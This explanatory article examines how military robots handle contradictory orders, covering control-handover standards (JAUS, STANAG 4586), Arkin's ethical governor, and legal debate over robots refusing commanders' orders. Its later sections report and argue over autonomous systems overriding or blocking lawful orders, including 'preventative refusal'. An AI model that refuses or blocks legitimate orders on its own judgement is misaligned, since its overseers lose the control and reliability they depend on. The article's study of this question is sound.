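# Contradictory orders in military robots: handing control back to a human officer and the risk of freezing

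## What conflicting orders, returned control and freezing mean

The US Department of Defense's policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Military robots, autonomous or not, work under orders from officers and standing rules that engineers build into the software before a mission. These instructions are contradictory when a robot cannot carry out all of them, whether they come from two people, from one person at two times, or from an order and a standing rule. The software may have a way to resolve the conflict, or it may hand back control, which means passing the decision to a human officer and waiting for the answer. It may also freeze, which means it stops working while it tries to decide.

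An invented example helps to distinguish the terms. A tracked robot with a machine gun stands at one end of a road bridge. At 6:00 a.m. a captain orders it to hold the bridge until noon and stop enemy vehicles from crossing. At 6:40 a major from a neighbouring unit orders it to withdraw two kilometres down the road. A minute later the radio fails. The robot's engine, cameras and gun still work, but nobody can contact it.

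Much of this already happens in Ukraine, though with people at the controls. *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) relays a claim by Ukrainian army officials that one remote-controlled ground vehicle with a machine gun held a front-line position for 45 days with no soldiers there, and was maintained and reloaded every 48 hours. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* (Noone, 2026) describes an operation near Dobropillya in which the operators of two armed ground vehicles and three aerial drones killed a five-man Russian squad. Larger attempts have followed. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes an assault by 28 armed ground robots, without soldiers, that Russian drones defeated.

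An operator who receives two incompatible orders can call someone and ask. The software has to handle the conflict if the link fails or the machine is working without an operator. According to Noone, Robert Tollast, a land-warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, thinks Ukraine will be working hard on full autonomy for ground vehicles because jamming threatens the satellite links they now depend on. Full autonomy may take some time, since machines that steer by camera still have difficulty with broken ground.

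### Five kinds of conflict

The two orders at the bridge could clash in several ways, depending on details that the scene leaves open.

If the captain and the major both have some claim to command the robot, each order is valid on its own, and the question is whose authority takes precedence. The answer depends on the command arrangements, which the robot can use only if someone loaded them beforehand, because its sensors can't detect authority at the bridge. The second superior may also be another robot. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Office of Naval Research, suggest that robots working as a team may need a chain of command among themselves.

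Now suppose that the captain sent both messages, first the order to defend the bridge and then the order to withdraw. Normally the later order replaces the earlier one, because she has presumably changed her mind. But she may have meant the withdrawal to follow the defence. Messages can also arrive out of sequence, so the last one to arrive is not always the latest decision.

An order can conflict with the rules of engagement, which are directives from military authority on when and how force may be used. If those rules forbid fire close to a hospital, and the hospital stands beside the bridge, the order to stop enemy vehicles may be impossible to carry out lawfully with a machine gun. The rules can also conflict with one another. Lin and colleagues note that the laws of war and rules of engagement leave much room for contradictory or vague commands, and they give the duty to minimise civilian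 harm as an example. A soldier uses judgement to decide how many civilian deaths are too many in an attack on one high-ranking combatant, but a program may need a number that nobody has supplied.

An order can conflict with what a robot's sensors show. For example, a captain might give an order expecting enemy armour, but the robot's cameras show a line of buses with families in them. There is only one order here, but it rested on a belief that now looks false, and the captain might cancel it at once if she could see the picture. She might also have better information than the cameras provide, for instance that enemy troops have seized the buses.

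Two orders may conflict because one of them is forged or outdated. A message to withdraw may come from an enemy who has obtained the codes, or it may be a recording of a valid order from the day before. Only one of the orders is then valid, and the conflict disappears once someone identifies the other as false. Lin and colleagues raise the related danger of a rogue officer who overrides a machine's programming without authorisation. This is harder to detect than an outsider's forgery because the officer's codes may be genuine.

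These kinds of conflict can overlap. The major's message is newer than the captain's, comes from a different superior, and has not yet been checked. A rule that suits one kind of conflict can fail badly in another. Following the latest order works well when the captain changes her mind, but it surrenders the bridge when the latest order is a forgery. The robot therefore needs some idea of which kind of conflict it faces before it responds, and the people who have the necessary facts may be out of radio contact.

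### Five responses and their costs

A robot that receives contradictory orders can end up doing one of five things. One of them is freezing, which happens even though no designer would choose it.

| Response | At the bridge | The cost if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Obey one order by rule | The software ranks the orders by sender, time or type and carries out the one on top | The robot leaves a bridge that other troops rely on, or holds one that friendly artillery is about to shell |
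| Refuse | A built-in rule forbids the action, so the machine declines the order | A lawful and urgent order goes undone, perhaps while the officer plans on the assumption that it was carried out |
| Fall back | The machine does what its makers or operators set in advance for such cases | The preset action suits the situation they imagined and not the one at hand |
| Ask a human | The machine passes both orders to an officer and waits | The answer comes late, comes from someone who knows less than the sensors show, or never comes |
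| Freeze | The machine produces no useful action in time | The position may fall as if nobody held it, and commanders may not learn why |

Fallback behaviour is what the robot is set to do when it cannot decide or cannot reach anyone, such as hold, return or end the attack. Often the robot asks first and falls back if no answer arrives within a set time. These responses can overlap. Refusing an order does not settle what the robot does next, and at the bridge a robot that refuses to withdraw will in practice hold, which is what the captain wanted. An observer could not tell whether it had refused the major or obeyed the captain. The distinction still matters to whoever writes the software, because a refusal rule would apply to the same order no matter who gave it, unlike a ranking rule.

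### Stopping on purpose and freezing

Engineers or commanders plan a deliberate stop in advance. The software triggers it when a set condition holds, and the machine can still receive orders and report its status. Freezing means that the machine takes no useful action in the time available, although its hardware works. Nobody chose that result, and there may be no condition that someone could remove to end it.

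From the far bank the two can look the same: a robot on a bridge that neither moves nor fires. A status message would tell them apart, but a lost link (the loss of the radio or satellite connection between a machine and its operator) removes the message as well. Freezing can also involve a good deal of movement. Two terms from computer science help here:

- Deadlock is a standstill in which each process or rule waits for another to give way. The rule to hold might wait for a human to confirm the withdrawal, the radio might need higher ground before any confirmation could arrive, and the driving software might wait for the rule to hold to release it.
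- Oscillation is switching back and forth between options without completing any, and computer scientists call one form of it livelock. The robot sets off down the road, the order to hold regains priority, and the robot turns round.

In both examples each rule is reasonable on its own, and the trouble comes from the combination.

Neither a deliberate stop nor freezing is inherently safe. In *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), which draws on a meeting with technical experts, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards built-in fail-safes as important where human intervention is neither possible nor safe, but warns that even an immediate stop can do harm. One of its examples is a self-driving car that halts at speed on a busy highway, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air at all. A robot that halts on a bridge can block the road for ambulances and retreating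 troops, and leave the soldiers behind it without the fire support they were counting on.

The enemy can also capture a frozen robot. Lin and colleagues observe that robots may be easy to trap and recover intact, whereas tanks and aircraft usually suffer heavy damage before anyone captures them. They also note that an enemy who learns how to trigger a "kill switch" that shuts a robot off can use it as a weapon. The same would hold if contradictory orders always halted the robot, because an enemy could then easily put it out of action by sending one.

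There is also a case for holding fire, since a machine that does so does not shoot the wrong people. Lin and colleagues count a readiness to hold fire as a major safeguard against accidental deaths, but admit that it conflicts with protecting the robot from capture. The Department of Defense takes a position on this trade-off in its definition of failure. Minimising failures means reducing the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting mission objectives, not removing the risk by never engaging a target. Commanders and reviewers decide how much risk is acceptable.

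### How far a human is involved

Whether a person can sort out a conflict depends partly on the role which that person already has. There are three broad arrangements.

With **human approval of each attack**, the machine may search, track and aim, but it engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator can select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks. Many writers describe this as a human "in the loop", and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates it with the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons.

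With **human supervision and a veto**, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. People usually describe the operator as "on the loop", and the Pentagon calls the weapon an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

When a machine **operates without contact**, nobody can approve or veto its actions once it is on its way. Just Security cites the V2U, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target and dives on it). Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous, and its software can reportedly select and engage targets where radio control is impossible. The evidence for such operation is often disputed. For example, some analysts believe that the Turkish Kargu-2 drone attacked without a data link in Libya, but its manufacturer, STM, disputes that the weapon is fully autonomous.

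In practice, the arrangements differ in how the robot treats an operator's silence. Where each attack needs approval, the weapon does not fire until the operator responds. Under a veto, silence counts as consent, and unless the software also checks the link, it treats an officer whose radio is dead the same as one who has looked and agreed. When the radio fails at the bridge, a robot that needs approval can stand on the road but cannot defend it. A robot under a veto can go on shooting although its supervisor can no longer see or stop it, which means it is now operating without contact even though nobody ordered the change.

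The same machine can operate under different degrees of human control. The American arms company Anduril says its Altius drone can run a whole mission with an operator only supervising. Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final decision to engage. The degree of control can also vary by function. In what the ICRC calls shared control, a person controls the targeting while the machine steers itself. A robot may therefore need permission for every shot but not for driving away. This matters at the bridge because the orders to hold and to withdraw concern movement, while the Pentagon's categories concern the selection of targets.

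Official language does not always make clear which arrangement applies. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, pointed out that the 2012 version of the US directive neither required a human in the loop nor contained the phrase. In 2026 Bloomberg journalists reviewed a revised US targeting doctrine that anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and humans monitor it, in place of systems in which a human starts it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries their report, includes a Pentagon official's reply that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible if the doctrine describes future systems and the official was describing current practice, but they leave it unclear how long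 that practice will last.

### What a human needs in order to intervene

A person with the right to intervene may still be unable to do it. The ICRC lists three conditions, all of which have to hold:

- awareness of the situation, which the ICRC says must be continuous
- enough time to override the system, deactivate it or take back control
- a mechanism through which to act, meaning a communication link or physical controls on the machine.

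At the bridge, awareness would mean that the officer knows of both orders, sees what the cameras see, and can tell whether the robot is holding, withdrawing or stuck. Time runs out when the first vehicle reaches the bridge or the artillery opens fire. With the radio gone, the only remaining mechanism is a switch on the hull, if the makers fitted one and a soldier can reach it. An officer who lacks awareness, time or a mechanism can do little, even with the other two. For example, a perfect link is of little use to an officer who learns of the conflict two seconds before the gun fires.

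The ICRC does not regard the conditions as sufficient. People tend to trust a machine too much, which researchers call automation bias, and they may shift moral responsibility onto it. A sudden change from autopilot to manual control can also be catastrophic if the pilot does not have an up-to-date understanding of the flight. As one safeguard, the ICRC proposes designing weapons so that the operator always receives an alert, and has enough time to step in or give authorisation, before the system starts an attack. That would help with a dispute over whether to fire, but an order to leave a bridge involves no attack by the robot, so it would not trigger the alert, even if the withdrawal left a whole company exposed.

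## Two officers give one robot different orders

Armed forces already have a procedure for people in this position. Article 1024 of the US Department of the Navy's *United States Navy Regulations* (1990) tells a sailor what to do when an order cancels or changes one from another superior. If a sailor stood at the bridge in place of the robot, with the captain's order to hold it and the major's order to withdraw, the article would require three steps:

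1. The sailor immediately tells the major about the captain's order.
2. If the major insists, the sailor withdraws.
3. The sailor reports what happened to the captain as soon as practicable.

An officer in the sailor's place would follow the same steps, but would also show the major the original order (unless instructed not to) and set out the facts in writing. An officer who, like the major, makes someone act against the orders of a common superior must immediately report it to the officer whose orders he overrode and show that the public interest required it.

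Every step requires the sailor to communicate with an officer. The major may not know about the captain's order, and may drop his own when he hears of it. The sailor then needs an answer from him, because the article requires the major to insist, and silence doesn't count. The report to the captain lets her send someone else to the bridge before the enemy finds it empty.

Under the article, the major decides once he knows about both orders and must answer for his decision, so the sailor does not have to compare ranks. Other articles limit who may interfere with a superior's orders. Under Article 1051, only the senior officer present may change a duty without the permission of the superior who assigned it, and he must have a good reason and report the change. Authority also does not always follow rank. A commanding officer has authority over everyone attached to the command, whatever their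 rank, and a sentry has authority over everyone on his post within the limits of his orders. A robot given only the ranks of the captain and the major would lack much of what a sailor knows.

Software could imitate the procedure by having the robot send the major a standard message describing the captain's order, wait for him to confirm the withdrawal, and then report to the captain. But in the bridge example the radio fails a minute after the major's order arrives, and the article does not cover cases where the sailor cannot reach a superior.

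### How a robot accepts a controller

The Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems (JAUS) is a family of standards that lets control stations and unmanned vehicles from different makers exchange messages. *AS5710A JAUS Core Service Set*, from the engineering standards body SAE International, includes a service called access control. It lets only one controller at a time control a robot's functions, but a controller with more authority can take over.

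Authority here is a number. OpenJAUS's *Core_v1_1ServiceSet*, a software company's reference for developers, explains that each controller has an authority code, and that the robot's software stores a default value and a current value to compare it with. The code takes up one byte, so it can have 256 values. OpenJAUS's *AccessControl* sets out the rules for using it:

- **Request.** A station asks for control and states its code. If nobody has control, the software accepts any station whose code is at least equal to the default value.
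- **Takeover.** If another station has control, the software accepts the newcomer only if its code is higher than the current value. It sends a confirmation to the new controller and notifies the old one that it has lost control.
- **Rejection.** If the newcomer's code is equal or lower, the software replies that its authority is insufficient, and the existing controller stays.
- **Release.** The controller can give up control at any time.
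- **Timeout.** A timer runs while a station has control, and each renewed request from that station resets it. If the timer runs out, control ends.

The timeout covers cases where a controller stops communicating. In Active-IST, an open-source version of the service, a developer can set its length, and a controller that does not renew its claim within that time loses control.

Suppose the robot at the bridge has a default value of 50, the captain's station has a code of 100, and the major's has a code of 120. The captain takes control at 6:00. At 6:40 the major's station requests control, and the software accepts because 120 is higher than 100. From then on the robot ignores the captain's commands. When the radio fails at 6:41, the major's station can no longer renew its claim, the timer runs out, and the robot has no controller. The threshold then returns to the default of 50, so if contact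 returns, a station with a code of 60 could take control, although the software would have rejected it a few minutes earlier.

If the major's code had also been 100, the software would have rejected his request and left the captain in control, because when codes are equal, the officer already in control keeps it.

The exchange carries far less information than the sailor's conversation. In OpenJAUS's *RequestControl* (2019), the request has a single field, the authority code, which leaves no room for a reason or for the order the major intends to give. The notice to the captain's station also has one field. OpenJAUS's *RejectControl* lists two possible values for it, one for control released and one for a release that the software could not process. The captain therefore learns that she has lost the robot but not that it is leaving the bridge, and the major may never learn that she wanted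 it to stay.

### How one station hands a drone to another

NATO's standard for drone control stations, STANAG 4586, covers the transfer of a drone from one station to another. *Application of STANAG-4586 Ed. 4 based Standardization for Up-to-Dated Interoperability* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2019), by engineers at the South Korean company Hanwha Systems, describes how the transfer procedure has changed.

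Up to the third edition, the standard's messages passed only between a drone and a single station, so operators handing over a drone needed a separate voice line to check that the handover was working before, during and after it. The fourth edition, from April 2017, adds messages to request and grant a handover. The drone relays these directly to the other station, so the operators no longer need the voice line. Kim and colleagues expect the shorter procedure to reduce errors and lost connections, but they present a design without test results.

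This kind of handover depends on agreement, whereas a JAUS station with a higher code takes the robot without it. It is closer to the Navy's procedure because the people at both stations know that control is changing hands. But the messages cover only who controls the drone, so the two crews may still disagree about what it should do next. NATO states in a draft of the third edition that the standard does not define the concept of operations, which would cover how units share a drone in practice.

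Control of a drone can also be split. The standard has separate levels of control for the aircraft and for the payload (the cameras and other mission equipment), so one station may control the camera while another flies the drone. If the pilot turns for home while the camera operator still needs to watch a road, neither has exceeded their authority. Exclusive control does not prevent this conflict, because each already has exclusive control of a different part of the drone.

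The fourth edition makes one exception for a task under way. According to Kim and colleagues, a timer can stop other stations from taking control for a set period if the drone loses contact with its own station during an important event. Their example is a drone that has fired a guided weapon and must keep its laser on the target. Without the timer, another station could take over and move the laser while the weapon was in the air. But the timer would also prevent an officer who had just seen civilians near the target from taking control.

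### What exclusive control leaves open

Exclusive control prevents two stations from steering one robot at the same time by having the software ignore one of the operators. Without it, one operator could send the robot left while another sent it right, and the robot might obey each command as it arrived and go nowhere.

The access control rules do not determine what happens to a task under way when a valid new controller gives a conflicting order. When the major takes control of the robot and tells it to withdraw, the software could delete the captain's order to hold the bridge until noon, or suspend it until the major releases control. The choice matters if the major only wanted to let an ambulance past and releases the robot five minutes later. The robot then returns to its post if the software suspended the captain's order, but waits down the road with no orders if the software deleted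 it.

Under Article 1053 of the Navy's regulations, orders that put an officer in command of a task force stay in effect after the commander who issued them dies or is disabled, until a successor or higher authority revokes them. For robots, the JAUS timeout ends a silent controller's authority to give new commands, but developers still have to decide whether the earlier commands remain in force.

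NATO's standard does offer a way to detect some conflicts. In the third edition, a station can send a drone several activities with conditions attached, such as doing something after waypoint 3 and before waypoint 9. The drone's software reports whether each condition can be satisfied and sends updates if circumstances change during the flight. The conditions are numbered, so the operator can see which one is causing the problem. A similar system on the robot at the bridge could show the major that "withdraw now" is incompatible with "hold until noon". This would match the sailor's first step, telling the second superior about the earlier order, but the system would not choose between the orders.

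The fourth edition also lets a drone start the exchange. If its sensors detect a possible collision, the software proposes a prepared manoeuvre and prompts the operator to accept or refuse it. Kim and colleagues also describe this process for bad weather and emergency recovery. Designers could use the same sequence of messages to ask an officer about contradictory orders, as long as the officer is available to answer.

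### Three rules for ranking orders

When nobody can answer, the software has to choose an order by rule. The three obvious rules are ones lawyers have long used to decide between conflicting statutes: the higher authority prevails over the lower, the later order over the earlier, and the more specific order over the more general.

In a second invented example, a general orders all vehicles at 10:00 to hold their positions. At 10:20 a captain orders vehicle 3 to withdraw from the bridge it is standing on. The vehicle has no crew and cannot contact either officer.

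The general has the higher authority, so vehicle 3 holds its position. He is responsible for a larger area and may know that withdrawing would expose a neighbouring unit.

If the rule is to follow **the later order**, vehicle 3 obeys the captain and withdraws. Twenty minutes is a long time in a battle, and she may have newer information. But the rule is weaker here than when one person gives both orders, because the general has not changed his mind and the captain may not have heard his order.

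**The more specific order** is also the captain's, since it names one vehicle. She has presumably thought about vehicle 3 in particular, and the general probably has not. But he may have said "all vehicles" because he wanted no exceptions.

Before it ranks the orders, the software should check how far they conflict. Researchers who study multi-agent systems (groups of programs or robots that act under shared rules) call such orders norms, and two norms conflict where one requires what the other forbids. Here the conflict covers only vehicle 3. The other vehicles should still hold, so the software should exempt only vehicle 3 rather than cancel the general's order. It may even be able to satisfy both officers if the general only wanted to stop his vehicles from advancing, because vehicle 3 could leave the bridge and then hold its new position. His words alone do not show whether he would accept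 that.

### Why the rules need a ranking of their own

The rules give conflicting results for vehicle 3, so there must be a way to choose between them. The simple solution of following the majority would often favour the junior officer without anyone having decided that it should. In this case, two of the three rules favour the captain's order to withdraw, but those two are not really independent, because officers close to the fighting tend to give orders that are both later and narrower than those from headquarters.

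Voting can also fail completely. Suppose that at 10:30 a colonel, who knows about neither of the earlier orders, tells all units in the sector, infantry as well as vehicles, to advance across the river. Vehicle 3 now has three orders, and the software compares them in pairs:

- The general's order beats the colonel's, because he has the higher rank and his order is more specific (it covers vehicles only).
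- The colonel's order beats the captain's, because he has the higher rank and his order is later.
- The captain's order beats the general's, because hers is later and more specific.

Each order loses to another. Software that kept replacing its current order with the one that beat it would switch from holding to withdrawing, then to advancing, then back to holding. This oscillation would happen even though the rules gave a clear answer for every pair of orders.

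A ranking of the rules avoids the circle. The software applies the top rule first and turns to the next one only if the top rule leaves a tie. The outcome then depends on which rule comes first:

| Rule applied first | General and captain only | With the colonel's order | How the result could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher authority | Hold | Hold | The captain has seen the enemy place explosives on the bridge |
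| Later order | Withdraw | Advance | The colonel would not have given his order if he had known about the others |
| More specific order | Withdraw | Withdraw | The general wanted no exceptions |

None of these rankings is right in every battle. Putting authority first keeps a large plan coordinated, while putting the specific order first gives more freedom to the officer on the spot. Commanders should choose the ranking, because programmers have no special knowledge of how much freedom a captain should have. Any ranking also assumes that the orders are genuine and lawful.

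The Navy and JAUS handle conflicting orders differently. Under the Navy's article, a human driver would obey the later order if the officer who gave it insisted after hearing about the earlier one. Here, the driver would tell the captain about the general's order, withdraw if she insisted, and report to the general.

JAUS puts authority first, but the same two orders can produce different results depending on whether the general's station is still in control. If it still has control of vehicle 3 at 10:20, the software refuses the captain's request and the vehicle holds. If it sent its order at 10:00 but has since released control or lost it through a timeout, the captain's station can take over, provided its code meets the default value, and the vehicle withdraws.

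### When orders tie

Even a full ranking can fail to settle which order a robot should follow. Two captains of equal authority might, in the same minute, give equally specific orders for vehicle 3 to leave the bridge, one sending it to the north bank and the other to the south.

The third edition of NATO's standard records times in thousandths of a second, so software built to it would almost always find that one order came later. But a half-second gap doesn't show which captain was better informed, so designers would have to decide how close together two orders must be to count as simultaneous.

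Choosing the more specific order can also fail to resolve a conflict. One order may name vehicle 3, while another covers every vehicle on the bridge but applies only if shells land within 100 metres. The first order is narrower about which vehicle it covers and the second about when it applies, so neither is more specific overall.

The software then needs a tie-breaker. JAUS leaves the existing controller in place, which is quick and predictable but favors whoever took control first. This rule also can't resolve a conflict between two orders from the same station, because that station is the existing controller in either case.

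An arbitrary tie-breaker would always keep the vehicle from freezing, but it is hard to defend. NATO's standard gives each station a unique identification number, and a designer could let the lowest number win, although the standard does not suggest this. The numbers begin with a country code, which is 2 for Belgium and 27 for the United States, so a Belgian station would win every tie with an American one, and no commander would accept that as a reason to leave a bridge.

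The remaining option is to refer the tie to someone with authority over both captains. Navy regulations take this approach when a directive creates extra administrative work for commands outside the issuing officer's chain of command. The first common superior of the affected commands has to agree. For vehicle 3, that person might be the battalion commander. Unlike a tie-breaker, he could ask each captain what they had seen and decide on the merits, but the vehicle would have to contact him first.

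## An order to attack a house with children inside

An order can also conflict with a rule that engineers built into the robot. Lin and colleagues describe a case in which a commander orders a robot to attack a house that harbours insurgents. The robot's sensors can see through walls and detect many children inside. It refuses the order because it is programmed, based on the rules of engagement, to minimise civilian casualties.

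Ranking the two instructions does not help much. The rule comes from a higher authority than the commander, but that authority also wants robots to obey their commanders. Her order is later and more specific, but she may not have known about the children when she gave it.

### Who knows more, and who answers for the result

Lin and colleagues ask whether the army should defer to the robot, which may have the better view of the house, or to the officer, whose order is legitimate as far as she knows. The officer may have information the robot lacks, such as a report that the insurgents are about to drive a bomb to a market. She may also have known about the children and decided that the attack was still justified. The order "attack the house" includes none of this, so the software cannot tell whether she is unaware of the children or has already taken them into account.

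It is also unclear who is responsible for what happens after a refusal, for example if the insurgents leave the house and kill people. An army could stipulate that the commanding officer is always responsible. Lin and colleagues think this may be too simple, because a procurement officer or the manufacturer may be at fault if poor testing let a design problem through. They add that allowing robots to refuse orders may lead human soldiers to refuse orders in more situations, which could be good or bad.

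The rule to "minimise civilian casualties" is vague. Read literally, it would stop the robot from ever attacking, because a robot that never attacks causes no civilian casualties. Lin and colleagues ask whether the rule forbids an attack only if it would kill more civilians than combatants, or also if it would kill at least half as many. If there are five insurgents and four children in the house, the first version permits the attack and the second forbids it.

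### How Arkin's governor tests an attack

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has tried to turn such rules into software. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the US Army Research Office gave him a three-year, $300,000 grant. His "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine running within safe limits, checks every proposed use of lethal force. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out.

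The governor applies two types of rule. Forbidding constraints describe attacks that the robot must not make, and come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Obligating constraints describe attacks that the mission requires. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) argue that a robot should use lethal force only if no constraint forbids it and at least one obligates it.

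An attack has to pass four tests:

1. **Identification.** The robot's perception software estimates how certain it is that the target is what it seems to be. The estimate must reach a threshold chosen for the mission.
2. **Prohibitions.** No forbidding constraint may apply. One constraint in the prototype, for example, rules out attacks on targets near a cultural landmark.
3. **Obligations.** At least one obligating constraint must apply.
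4. **Proportionality.** The software searches the available weapons and firing positions for a combination that can destroy the target with the least harm to bystanders. That harm must stay within a limit, which rises with the military importance of the target.

If λ is the certainty, τ the threshold, H the expected harm and L the limit for a target of importance N, the robot may fire only when

λ ≥ τ, no forbidding constraint is true, at least one obligating constraint is true, and H ≤ L(N).

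If any of these conditions fails, the governor blocks the attack, reports the constraint responsible to the operator, and lets the robot plan something else. Holding fire is the default and doesn't have to pass any test.

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone. One scenario was based on a 2006 incident in which the US military declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. The drone found enemy fighters in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack. In another scenario, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

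These simulations tested the governor's logic but not a robot's ability to recognise a child. The team assumed that accurate identification would eventually be possible, and used hypothetical figures for the weapons. In a 2007 report, quoted by Schneier (2008) in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, Arkin described his first steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision". According to *Communications of the ACM*, it was unclear when, if ever, the Defense Department intended to use the system.

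### The house in the governor

Suppose the robot is sure that insurgents are in the house, so the attack passes the identification test. Whether it passes the second test depends on the wording of the prohibitions. A ban on attacking hospitals does not cover a house. A ban on targeting civilians may not apply either, because the insurgents are the target and the children are bystanders.

The attack passes the third test only if the mission's constraints require the robot to attack targets like this one. If the commander chose the house after launch and no constraint covers it, the robot will hold fire even if no children are inside.

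The children matter most in the proportionality test. The prototype used these limits:

| Military importance of the target | Greatest harm to bystanders allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

If the deaths of many children count as high harm, the robot refuses when the target's importance is between 1 and 4. At 5 it attacks with the children inside, unless the search finds a less harmful way to hit the insurgents. For the same order and sensor data, the result therefore depends on a number that someone assigned to the target. Arkin's team stressed that the values were hypothetical, but a working governor would need real ones.

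A correct refusal could still leave the robot stuck. In the prototype, the robot resumes its mission after the governor blocks an attack. If the mission is to attack the house, the robot may propose the same attack again, and the governor will block it again. The governor also reassesses the evidence each time, so it could permit the attack or block it as children move in and out of the sensors' view. The robot might then alternate between approaching the house and turning away. To prevent this, designers would need a rule for ending the attempt. The US directive has such a rule for attacks that a weapon cannot complete as planned.

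### Overriding a refusal

Arkin and colleagues ask whether a lethal robot may refuse an unethical order and answer "an unequivocal yes", but they also describe a way for people to overrule the refusal. To override a refusal to attack the house, the commander would see each constraint that the attack violates, with an explanation, and would have to tick each one off. A second person, ideally her immediate superior, would have to authorise the override separately. The system would then send a record to military lawyers and international authorities.

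Arkin and colleagues regard an overridden robot as an extension of the soldier, no longer as autonomous, and the people who overrode it accept all responsibility for what it does. They would reserve overrides for an "imminent catastrophe", a condition taken from the philosopher Michael Walzer, and they suggest that it may be wiser to leave the option out. Without it, the system "can only err on the side of not firing". Stopping an attack is much easier, since one operator can do it immediately without reading any explanation.

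The software combines these decisions with an exclusive-or operation, which is a flaw because an active override reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose the robot's sensors miss the children and the governor permits the attack. The commander sees the children on another camera and overrides the governor to stop the robot. A minute later the sensors detect the children, and the governor changes its decision to "do not fire". If her override is still active, it reverses that decision too, and the weapon can fire. The rule requiring two people would prevent this only if the software applied it again whenever the governor's decision changed. A separate stop command that always took priority would be safer.

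The design partly settles who is responsible. Before a mission, the operator has to accept each obligation on screen and type their name. The people who write the rules, and those who translate them into code, also take on responsibility, so they would presumably have to answer for a bad refusal. There is little evidence that this works. In the feasibility test, an experimenter played an untrained user, and the system displayed the correct obligations and prohibitions. Arkin and colleagues did not yet know whether such advice makes operators follow the law more closely.

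### What Article 57 requires

The legal case for refusal begins with Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and tactics that minimise harm to civilians. They must not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", and they must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the attack breaks these rules. The ICRC notes that what these duties mean in practice is often controversial, mainly because people disagree about which precautions are feasible.

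The presence of children does not automatically make an attack on the house unlawful. Insurgents who use a house can make it a military target, and attacking it is then unlawful if the expected civilian deaths would be excessive. But whoever controls the attack must reconsider it once the children are discovered. If only the robot has detected them, and it can neither stop nor alert anyone, nobody can reconsider the attack.

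In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, legal scholars Grimal and Pollard (2021) make the most detailed proposal for robots that refuse orders. They argue that a robot that can make extra checks on a target must also be able to refuse an order. They also claim that commanders will sometimes be legally required to use such a robot, because choosing another weapon that harms more civilians would breach the duty to take precautions. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but Grimal and Pollard cite the ICRC's view that the duty is customary law, which binds every state.

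Their "robot rules of engagement" put each order through a series of checks. The software authenticates the order and then asks whether the target is military, whether the attack is proportionate, and whether the attacker has taken all practicable precautions. It goes on to compare the order with treaties, military manuals and national rules of engagement, and looks for signs that the person giving it is acting out of revenge or fear. If an order fails a check, the software can respond in three ways:

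- **Passive refusal** informs the officer of the problem and allows her to give a similar order again.
- **Active refusal** rejects the order immediately but still allows similar ones.
- **Preventative refusal** rejects the order and blocks similar ones in future.

Grimal and Pollard suggest that such checks might have prevented the American warship USS Vincennes from shooting down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. In their view, the software might have detected the aircraft's identification signal.

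Armies would not all want the same rules for their robots. According to Grimal and Pollard, American soldiers may disobey an order only if it is clearly unlawful, whereas German practice also requires orders to respect human dignity and serve a military purpose. Grimal and Pollard would program robots with the law and national rules of engagement, but without a separate test for human dignity. They think such a test would be very difficult to code, but their main reason for leaving it out is that war itself damages human dignity by deliberately sacrificing lives for military objectives.

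Grimal and Pollard's own flowchart shows how easily someone can make a mistake when turning law into instructions. At the proportionality step, the machine checks whether the value of the target is excessive compared with the military advantage, and refuses if it is not. The law requires comparing civilian harm with military advantage, as they explain correctly elsewhere. Even with the right comparison, the machine would refuse proportionate attacks and let excessive ones through to the next check.

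### The case against refusal

Commanders need to know that their troops will carry out lawful orders. If the robot at the house was supposed to cover an infantry assault, its refusal could leave the soldiers exposed in the street. An officer who has seen this happen once may stop relying on robots or look for ways to keep the checks from triggering.

Arthur Holland Michel raises a different objection about control in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, an essay for the Center for War Studies at the University of Southern Denmark. He argues that preventing a person from breaking the law is not the same as enabling them to comply with it. If the robot blocks the commander's attack, the children survive, but she has not chosen to spare them. He thinks this weakens her ability to follow the law deliberately, and that the problem gets worse the more closely the refusal software matches the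 law.

He accepts that the practical consequences may be the same as if the robot had deliberately complied with the law, so the objection matters little to anyone who cares only about whether the children live. It matters more for responsibility. A human soldier who refused to attack the house would also thwart the commander, but the soldier could answer for the decision to comply with the law, whereas nobody may have made that decision when a robot refuses.

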